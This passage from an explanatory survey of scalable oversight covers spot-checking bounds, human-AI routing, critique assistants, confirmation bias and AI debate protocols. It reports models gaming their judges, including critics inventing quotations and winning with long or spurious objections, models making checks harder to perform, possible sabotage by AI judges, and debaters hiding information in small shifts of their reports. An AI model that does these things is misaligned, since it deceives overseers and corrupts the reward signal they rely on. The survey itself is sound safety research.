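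- c is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly

In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong passes a false claim. The chance that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The judge rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check. A false claim passes n checks with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ. A true claim passes them with probability at least cⁿ if the model always supplies the evidence the judge needs. If the model supplies it with probability a for each check, the lower bound becomes (ac)ⁿ.

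If each check exposes a false claim half the time (q = 0.5), the bounds for judges who perform 95% or 99% of checks correctly are as follows.

| Checks | False claims accepted, at most (95%) | True claims accepted, at least (95%) | False claims accepted, at most (99%) | True claims accepted, at least (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 50.5% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% | 12.9% | 97.0% |
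| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.1% | 90.4% |

More checks protect against false claims but give the judge more chances to reject a true one by mistake. A more careful judge accepts many more of the true claims but catches few additional false ones. These are worst-case figures, since some of the judge's mistakes would happen to give the right result.

The number of checks needed depends on how likely each one is to catch an error. When a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, a known shortcut using random numbers catches a wrong result at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such checks accept a wrong result less than 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication gives a weaker limit on accepting a wrong result, 6.2%, because Zhang and colleagues assume that people are more likely to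 make a mistake during one long calculation.

The schedule is much harder to check this way. With 100 requirements and an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly, the organiser needs 332 random checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. If the organiser picks only a fifth of the checks at random and uses the rest to follow up suspicions, the total rises to 1,663. Long before then, the organiser would almost certainly have made a mistake that could lead them to reject a good schedule. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better.

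The figures for human reliability in these examples are assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people. They ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but without prescribed checks or a fixed threshold for acceptance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without a change. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model. The difference between 6% and 9% could be due to chance.

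On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. This may be because it lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A stronger pair did better on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 73% of the correct first answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

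Prescribed checks could also produce a better training signal than free conversation. If a judge uses five of the checks in the table and performs each one correctly 95% of the time, the judge approves a true claim at least 77% of the time and a false one at most 4%. Training would therefore favour true claims. A false claim might still pass if the judge randomly draws the wrong checks, but the model can't learn to control which checks are drawn.

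However, the model might learn to make the judge's part harder, for example by supplying the right entries for Lee's sessions in a format that people easily misread. The guarantee holds only if c remains a valid bound in such cases, so a developer can't set c from people's average success on ordinary ones.

Many tasks also lack suitable checks. The organiser can list everything a conflict-free schedule requires, but nobody can list everything that good advice about whether to sue a business partner requires. A client could still check whether the cases the model cites exist, but they can't calculate how much confidence a pass should give them without knowing how often bad advice would fail that check.

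## Help from AI assistants

A client who can't check a model's legal advice could ask another AI for help. The assistant could look up the cases the model cites, list weak points in the advice, or judge the advice itself. UK AISI's formulation allows such assistants if they know less than the model in training, but they may still be better judges than the person they help.

It is easy to overrate a team of a person and an AI by comparing it only with the person alone. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and 78% of the time with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The help has improved the person's verdicts, but the developer would get better labels from the AI alone. Complementarity means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, which here would require being right more than 80% of the time.

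In a December 2024 forum post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways to combine human and AI judgment. In rater assistance, the AI helps a person judge, for example by pointing out flaws, and the person gives the verdict. In hybridization, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule determines whose verdict counts for each item.

### What a routing rule can gain

Suppose Nadia and an AI each judge whether 100 programs work. Nadia gets 70 right and the AI gets 80 right, and the AI marks 20 of its judgments as uncertain.

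| | All 100 programs | The 20 the AI is unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 3 |
| Only Nadia right | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 5 |

A perfect rule for choosing between Nadia and the AI would always pick whoever is right. It would fail only on the 10 programs that both get wrong, so its accuracy would be 90%. This maximum depends on how often they are wrong about the same program. It would be 80% if Nadia were wrong wherever the AI was, 94% if their errors were independent, and 100% if they were never wrong together.

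A real rule has to guess who is right. If the developer uses Nadia's verdicts on the 20 programs the AI is unsure about, then

gain = items sent to the person that only the person gets right − items sent to the person that only the AI gets right

Giving Nadia the 20 programs adds 6 correct judgments and loses 3, so accuracy rises to 83%, a gain of 3 points out of a possible 10. Four of the programs that only Nadia gets right stay with the AI because it is confidently wrong about them. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 20 programs would on average include 2 that only Nadia gets right and 4 that only the AI gets right, and accuracy would fall to 78%.

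Good calibration is not enough either, because an AI may be unsure about the same programs that Nadia finds hard, and sending her those does not help.

### Hybridization in practice

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. People recruited online checked the same sentences without the AI's help.

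| Judge | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The combination beat the AI alone because people were much better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. However, the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller with a threshold fixed in advance.

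*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested hybridization on a wider mix of problems, including graduate-level science, long stories and the detection of deception, and the gain nearly disappeared. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.9% of 952 test items right, and a majority vote of people without special expertise got 49.9%. The best rule for routing items between the two reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

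Xu and colleagues report that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy, but the routing rules could not identify those items. On the 122 test items from the set where the AI was least confident, it scored 37.7% and people scored 35.2%, so its low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for people too. On the deception tasks, its confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

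### Relying on an assistant too much or too little

With rater assistance, the judge decides item by item whether to follow the AI assistant. Over-reliance means following the assistant when the judge, given what they can see, would do better not to, and under-reliance means ignoring it when following it would be better.

Suppose an assistant correctly assesses 80% of programs in any language, while a judge correctly assesses 90% of programs in a familiar language and 50% in an unfamiliar one. If half the programs are in each language, the judge can reach 85% accuracy by keeping their own verdict on the familiar programs and taking the assistant's on the rest. Accuracy falls by 5 points, to 80%, if the judge over-relies on the assistant by always following it, and by 15 points, to 70%, if the judge under-relies on it by never following it.

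A judge who agrees with a wrong answer is therefore not always relying too much on the assistant. Even at their best, this judge accepts wrong verdicts on a tenth of all programs, because they cannot tell which unfamiliar programs the assistant has misjudged.

Experiments often use cruder measures. Jain and colleagues record over-reliance when people do worse with help than without it on items the assistant gets wrong, which is close to the definition above. But they record under-reliance whenever a person is wrong and the assistant is right. They found under-reliance with every kind of help, which is less worrying than it sounds, because a judge could avoid it entirely only by knowing whenever the assistant was right.

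### Whether assisted people beat the assistant

They usually haven't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect of combining |
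|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Against the better, when people were better | +0.46 |
| Against the better, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Results were better when people created something than when they chose between options, but judging outputs is a matter of choosing between options.

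Two tasks from a single earlier study show the pattern. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. They would also have reached 69% by accepting the AI's verdict on a random 78% of the reviews and using their own judgment on the rest, so there is no sign that they knew when to trust it. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

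The assistants in these experiments predate most current models and mainly offered a verdict. An assistant can instead criticise the output and leave the verdict to the judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

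Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. They paid programmers to insert bugs into ChatGPT's programs so that the bugs' locations would be known. CriticGPT caught many more of these than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. It also reported more problems that did not exist. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, reviewers who worked from CriticGPT's comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT and reported fewer false problems. CriticGPT alone could have cut its false reports only by missing more real bugs, so pairing it with a human had some advantage.

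CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and, in 24% of cases, lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed a false report.

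### Showing evidence and withholding the verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the 280 sentences that their rule sent to people. Accuracy rose significantly only when people saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected from them, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

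People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be that share, G the gain in people's accuracy when the AI is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. Then

net effect = aG − (1 − a)L

On these sentences, a was 0.605, so a loss of about 23 points would cancel a gain of 15. Across all 1,918 sentences, a was 0.877, and cancelling the same gain would take a loss of more than 100 points, which is impossible. Help that looks good on ordinary items can therefore be useless on the items a routing rule leaves for people.

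When people with the evidence judged the difficult sentences by majority vote, the accuracy of the whole system rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unassisted people were individually right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start, and the system reached 90.3% without assistance. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep retesting the assistant as the human judges improve.

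Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the items where the AI was least confident, individuals' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to fix on the first answer, even when the second was correct.

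In another condition, the AI split each item into smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This worked for some of the long stories but failed on every deception item in the low-confidence test set. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, the AI asked about gardening and never asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to correct the mistake.

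### Confirmation bias

Judges who expect a model to be right may look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this tendency with OpenAI models that are now long out of date. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered, questioned a chatbot, and then answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its first answer was correct on three of each person's four questions.

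People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The second score was significantly below the 75% they would have got by copying the chatbot's first answers. Half of them had read arguments for both options before the conversation. This made no significant difference overall, but those people did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Offering a bonus had no detectable effect.

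In the second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Extra checking can therefore make judges more confident in a wrong answer if they mostly find or notice evidence that supports it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who questioned a model beat both the model and people alone. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this doesn't prove that questioning did harm, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Many people may have answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. This is still complementarity, because people use their own knowledge to decide when to rely on the model, but the benefit shrinks as the model learns what only people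 knew.

### When the assistant has the same blind spots

An assistant is most useful when it catches what the judge misses. Ben, the judge who overlooks bugs in tidy code, picks the wrong program in 30% of pairs. A critic that finds every bug in untidy code and none in tidy code would find 70% of the bugs but leave his error rate at 30%. If Ben instead accepted the reports of a critic that finds 60% of bugs in tidy and untidy code alike, his error rate would fall to 12%.

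A critic that reports nothing can also mislead. Suppose 30% of tidy programs have a bug, the critic never raises a false alarm, and Ben believes it finds 90% of bugs. When it reports nothing, he puts the chance of a bug at about 4%. If it finds only 10% of bugs in tidy code, the true chance is about 28%.

The same reasoning applies when the assistant shares the strong model's blind spots, and training makes the problem worse. The strong model loses reward for mistakes that either the judge or the assistant catches, so it is left with mistakes that both miss.

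An assistant can be useful even if it shares an origin with the strong model. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to write summaries and to criticise them, and the critiques helped people find flaws in the models' own summaries. A model can often detect a mistake after making it. But Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques, and a model can't be expected to criticise a flaw it doesn't detect. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-4 guided some people's research into its own answers, which gave them no overall advantage.

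Using a different model to check a model's work may help. *ACT as Human* (2025) used AI models to label data and find likely errors, and got better results when one model checked another's labels than when a model checked its own. However, models from different developers still share many errors. As with human labels, errors that lean one way do the most harm. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found this when AI critics were used in automated searches for good machine-learning models. The searches tolerated critics' errors that had no consistent direction.

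An assistant can also pick up its judges' blind spots in training. If Ben rates critiques, he will reward complaints about untidy code, which he can confirm, and mark down true reports of bugs he can't see in tidy code. In both OpenAI studies, the people who supplied the critics' training data came from the same pool as those the critics later assisted.

Inserting bugs was partly a remedy for this, because a programmer who has just hidden a bug can recognise a critique that finds it. But McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs differ from a model's natural mistakes. They also warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. They did not train a model on the assisted labels, so their study can't show whether catching more bugs led to better programs.

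### Whether people still add anything

As AI judges improve, people have fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose an AI judge is right 95% of the time and people get half of its errors right. Perfect routing would raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and a rule that kept three tenths of that gain, as in Nadia's example, would add less than one point. If accuracy on ordinary items is all that matters, the developer may as well use the AI alone.

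Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep human judges anyway. AI abilities are uneven, so people may remain better at some kinds of problems. A strong model that has learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses may not fool a person with different weaknesses. AI judges might also deliberately sabotage the process, and institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI.

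There is little evidence for the first reason. People beat the AI on only one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, a test of deception, by 83.3% to 81.7%, which is a difference of one item out of 60. People did notice different things, such as the signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at technical threats, but no routing rule turned this difference into better results.

The argument from sabotage holds even if people are no better than the AI judge at anything. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the AI judge is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68% of items (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05). If the AI's accuracy drops to 75%, agreement falls to 60%, a change that a few hundred items would reveal. A weak judge can therefore notice that a better one has deteriorated. But an AI that failed only where people also fail would agree with them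 more often, so this check would miss it.

Jain and colleagues also argue that people are by definition the authority on human values. A commenter on the forum post objected that people answer the same question differently in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. The commenter added that an AI that could predict a committee's decision well enough could use its prediction instead of consulting the committee. Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and that people's values change.

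The reply is a good reason to have people test an AI judge, but testing takes far fewer human verdicts than labelling all the training data. The reply also concerns what people want from a model, and people have no special authority on other questions, such as whether a program works.

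## Debate between two strong models

A critic that depends on its judges' approval may learn not to challenge their false beliefs. Debate instead rewards a model for beating an opponent. Two models argue for opposing answers in a zero-sum game, and a judge picks the winner. Both can be copies of the strong model, so the judge hears each side from a model that knows more than they do, without having to trust either.

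Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models by having two of them debate. The two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Neither has to defend a particular answer, so both may give the same one. After training, the developer can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

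The argument for debate has three premises:

- each debater can find the errors in the other's case
- a lie is harder to defend than to refute
- the judge can settle the last small step on which the debaters disagree

If all three hold, a model that gives a false answer should probably lose, so training would favour true answers even to questions the judge could never answer alone.

### From a long claim to one checkable step

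Suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,024 but can't count them. One model, the proposer, says 173. The right number is 172, and a second model, the critic, disputes the answer. The proposer now has to give a figure for each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 173. It says 97 for the lower half and 76 for the upper half. The upper half contains 75, so the critic disputes that figure and the proposer has to split it again. After ten splits only one number is left, say 1,001. The proposer has counted it as prime, but the judge can divide it by 7 and see that it isn't.

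This is a small version of an example from Irving and colleagues. The judge does ten additions and checks one number. A range a million times longer would need only about 20 more splits. The proposer can't hide a false total by choosing its figures cleverly, because at least one of the two halves must also be false. If the proposer had said 172 and split the total honestly, the critic would have had nothing to attack.

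The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. A debater loses if one of their points is refuted, even if the others were good. If both debaters play perfectly, this format lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

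*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large code change might go. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which calls a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that it covers a different version from the one the company runs. The judge can look up the version number without reading the code.

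### When neither model can find the error

Two copies of a model share its blind spots. If the model hasn't learned that two drugs interact, a debate between its copies won't reveal the interaction, even if training makes the critic search thoroughly for errors.

A critic may also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes (2020), in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated arguments problem after it came up in debate experiments. For example, a proposer might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. The proposer divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. The critic knows that one of them does but can only guess which, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. After three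 rounds of splitting, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The judge can't just take the critic's word that there is an error somewhere, because a critic could say that about any honest argument too long to check.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power. But the protocols require the proposer to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the code change, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

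In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, the proposer still splits its claim into parts, but the critic now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The proposer then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If the proposer named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the error in the probability.

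In the factor example, the critic can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, which makes the whole claim false even though each part is 90% likely to be true. If the proposer picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The critic doesn't need to be able to locate the factor, as long as the proposer can't locate it either.

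A dishonest critic could say the same about ten parts that are all true. The honest proposer would then gain 0.1 by challenging any of them. With a thousand parts it would gain only 0.001, which is too little to separate honest arguments from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If the conclusion needs all ten parts, ρ is 10. Now suppose the conclusion needs only a majority of the papers on a subject to support it, and two thirds do. Then ρ is 4, however many papers there are, because a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The protocol can reject a true claim if every argument for it is too fragile, but it doesn't accept false ones in exchange. (A July 2026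 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

An honest proposer can often find a more robust argument. For example, the quick test for primes has many versions. A prime passes all of them, while an odd number that isn't prime fails at least three quarters. If a model falsely claims that a number passes every version, a critic can refute the claim by trying a few at random.

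*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol. The critic either shows that the proposer's argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or picks one part to dispute. Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random finds one that doesn't support the claim about a quarter of the time. If the proposer relies on only 50 papers, a single miscounted paper could overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The critic can then object that the argument is too fragile.

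If each part has to be split again before it can be settled, the critic must pick a flawed part in every round, and the probabilities multiply. Over three rounds, the critic reaches a false step in about one debate in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing the lie. Checking every part at every level would take nearly a million checks.

Honesty is the best strategy for both models in this protocol, regardless of the question or what the other model does. The 2025 protocol guarantees honest answers only on average across questions, and the critic's winning strategy depends on the proposer's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human verdicts but no information about how people reach them.

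These theorems assume that the human judges the last step correctly. Ben, the judge who misses bugs in tidy code, would still give the wrong verdict if the debate narrowed to one tidy but buggy function that he had to judge by reading.

### Whether a lie is harder to defend

Irving and colleagues first tested the second premise in a game where the players couldn't fake evidence. Two programs saw a handwritten digit. One named the right digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier that couldn't see the rest of the image. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won on 88.9% of images when the players chose the six. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit in advance and could change its answer during the game.

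When the dishonest player won, it had usually claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player couldn't point to the blank space that showed a digit wasn't an 8.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long story from QuALITY write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who hadn't read the whole story then chose between the answers. Neither one round of argument nor two significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

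Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters later raised people's accuracy from 60% to 88%.

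These results support the premise for cases where a quotation can expose a lie. They are weaker evidence about judges who have the facts but can't follow the reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from finding evidence. Consultancy is also easy to beat if the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, since a capable model that chose its own answer would usually defend a right one.

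In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied expert-level questions without hidden evidence. Two strong models began with different answers, one of them right. After a standard debate, weaker AI judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance. They were right 62.1% of the time when the models instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. But this alternative assumes that the models are trying to find the truth. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge has no opposing argument to consider.

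### Whether the judge can settle the last step

Debate can sometimes work even when the judge doesn't understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. The dispute narrows to a single inference about objects the judge has never heard of, but a judge with basic training in logic might still see that the conclusion follows.

One worry about debate is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If one model opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, its opponent may need to refute it with premises that both models accept but the judge rejects.

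*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on judges with strong prior beliefs, either mainstream or sceptical. Two AI models argued over claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, debate improved accuracy by about 15 points among judges with mainstream views but only about 5 among sceptics, who most needed correcting.

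In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether manipulative rhetoric can sway a judge. They had 369 people each read one of 68 AI-written debates about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants never saw the story, and they earned a bonus for a correct verdict. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique: repeatedly returning to its opening point, reasoning with a fallacy, describing ordinary facts in jargon, or arguing at greater length.

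The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This estimate is half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker when that speaker was manipulative (66.9%) and when the second speaker was (49.7%). The estimates for each of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

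The way the researchers selected the debates may have inflated the effect. They first showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one changed its verdict in favour of the manipulative side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. Suppose the AI judges split three to three on the original debate and each then changes its verdict at random 10% of the time. A version passes with probability

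(1 − 0.9³) × 0.9³ ≈ 20%

even if the technique has no effect, and repeated attempts will eventually produce one that passes. Chance changes like these wouldn't carry over to people. But some versions may have passed because that side happened to argue better, and the study would then credit the technique with the difference.

The size of this inflation is unknown because people never judged the rejected versions. The 8.6 points come from manipulation that had already worked on at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt would probably have a smaller effect. A trained debater might have a larger one, since training selects persuasive arguments from far more attempts.

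The researchers also rewrote only the manipulative side's arguments, so the opponent had no chance to point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. The study therefore shows that judges are vulnerable to manipulation, but not that debate fails to protect them. The longer arguments also included an extra reason with supporting facts, so their effect may not have come from length alone.

Even in the debates without manipulation, people named the culprit only about 51% of the time, no better than chance. The cases were hard, because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious, but both sides had access to the same evidence.

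Recognising manipulation may help judges resist it. The 30% of judges who could identify the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Irving and colleagues suggested clearer instructions, training for judges and majority votes, which the next section covers.

### A right verdict with a slanted case

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a distorted view of the facts. Suppose two models debate whether a company should recall a product, and the recall is justified. The model arguing for the recall has ten sound arguments and needs only three to win. If it picks the three that make one supplier look careless, the judge reaches the right verdict from true statements but thinks worse of the supplier than the full evidence would justify.

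*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) analyses this problem using the 2023 protocol, in which the proposer reports a series of probabilities and loses only if the critic successfully challenges one as inaccurate. The judge has to allow a small margin of error, so a proposer can shift its reports slightly within that margin to convey information about something other than the question, with little reduction in its chance of winning. The amount of information grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so many small shifts can add up. In the paper's partial remedy, the critic also checks whether the reports keep deviating from human judgement over several rounds.

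This result comes from a mathematical model and isn't evidence that trained debaters behave this way. The risk also depends on how the developer uses the debate. If the developer uses only the verdict as a reward, the slant doesn't enter the training signal directly, but a judge who now distrusts the supplier may bring that distrust to the next case.

### Debate as a source of reward

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training has made a system honest. One step in the argument is that debate supplies a reliable reward.

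*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tested whether debate improves the labels that would become such a reward. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution. A critic, using the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, with access to both the problem and the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the first model defending its own answer. This is a form of consultancy in which no model is forced to defend a wrong answer. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

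| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, but remained significant. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This correction matters more for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

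Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. A wide gap in problem-solving ability wasn't enough. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% of those in debates, where it tended to summarise the critic instead. Five pairings are too few to establish this pattern as a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on debate. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference.

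A better label doesn't guarantee a better model, because training can lead the model to errors that are rare in ordinary answers. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a mathematics model that had learned to imitate its judge, by adding a critic to the same training setup. One model wrote a solution as the proposer and tried to show as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

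Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on correct marks reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. After the peak, accuracy fell without the critic, but with it the model stayed close to its best for much longer. This stability matters more than the two extra points to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as large and only half of each batch for solutions.

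The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every debate. The researchers then penalised it for exceeding a limit, set between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the proposer reply to the criticism raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Rebuttals can therefore help in training, even though they did not improve the labels in the May study.

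These results are evidence against the idea that lies are generally harder to defend. A false objection takes one sentence to make but may take several to refute. Kenton and colleagues also used known answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when trained to do so. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

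### When debate helps

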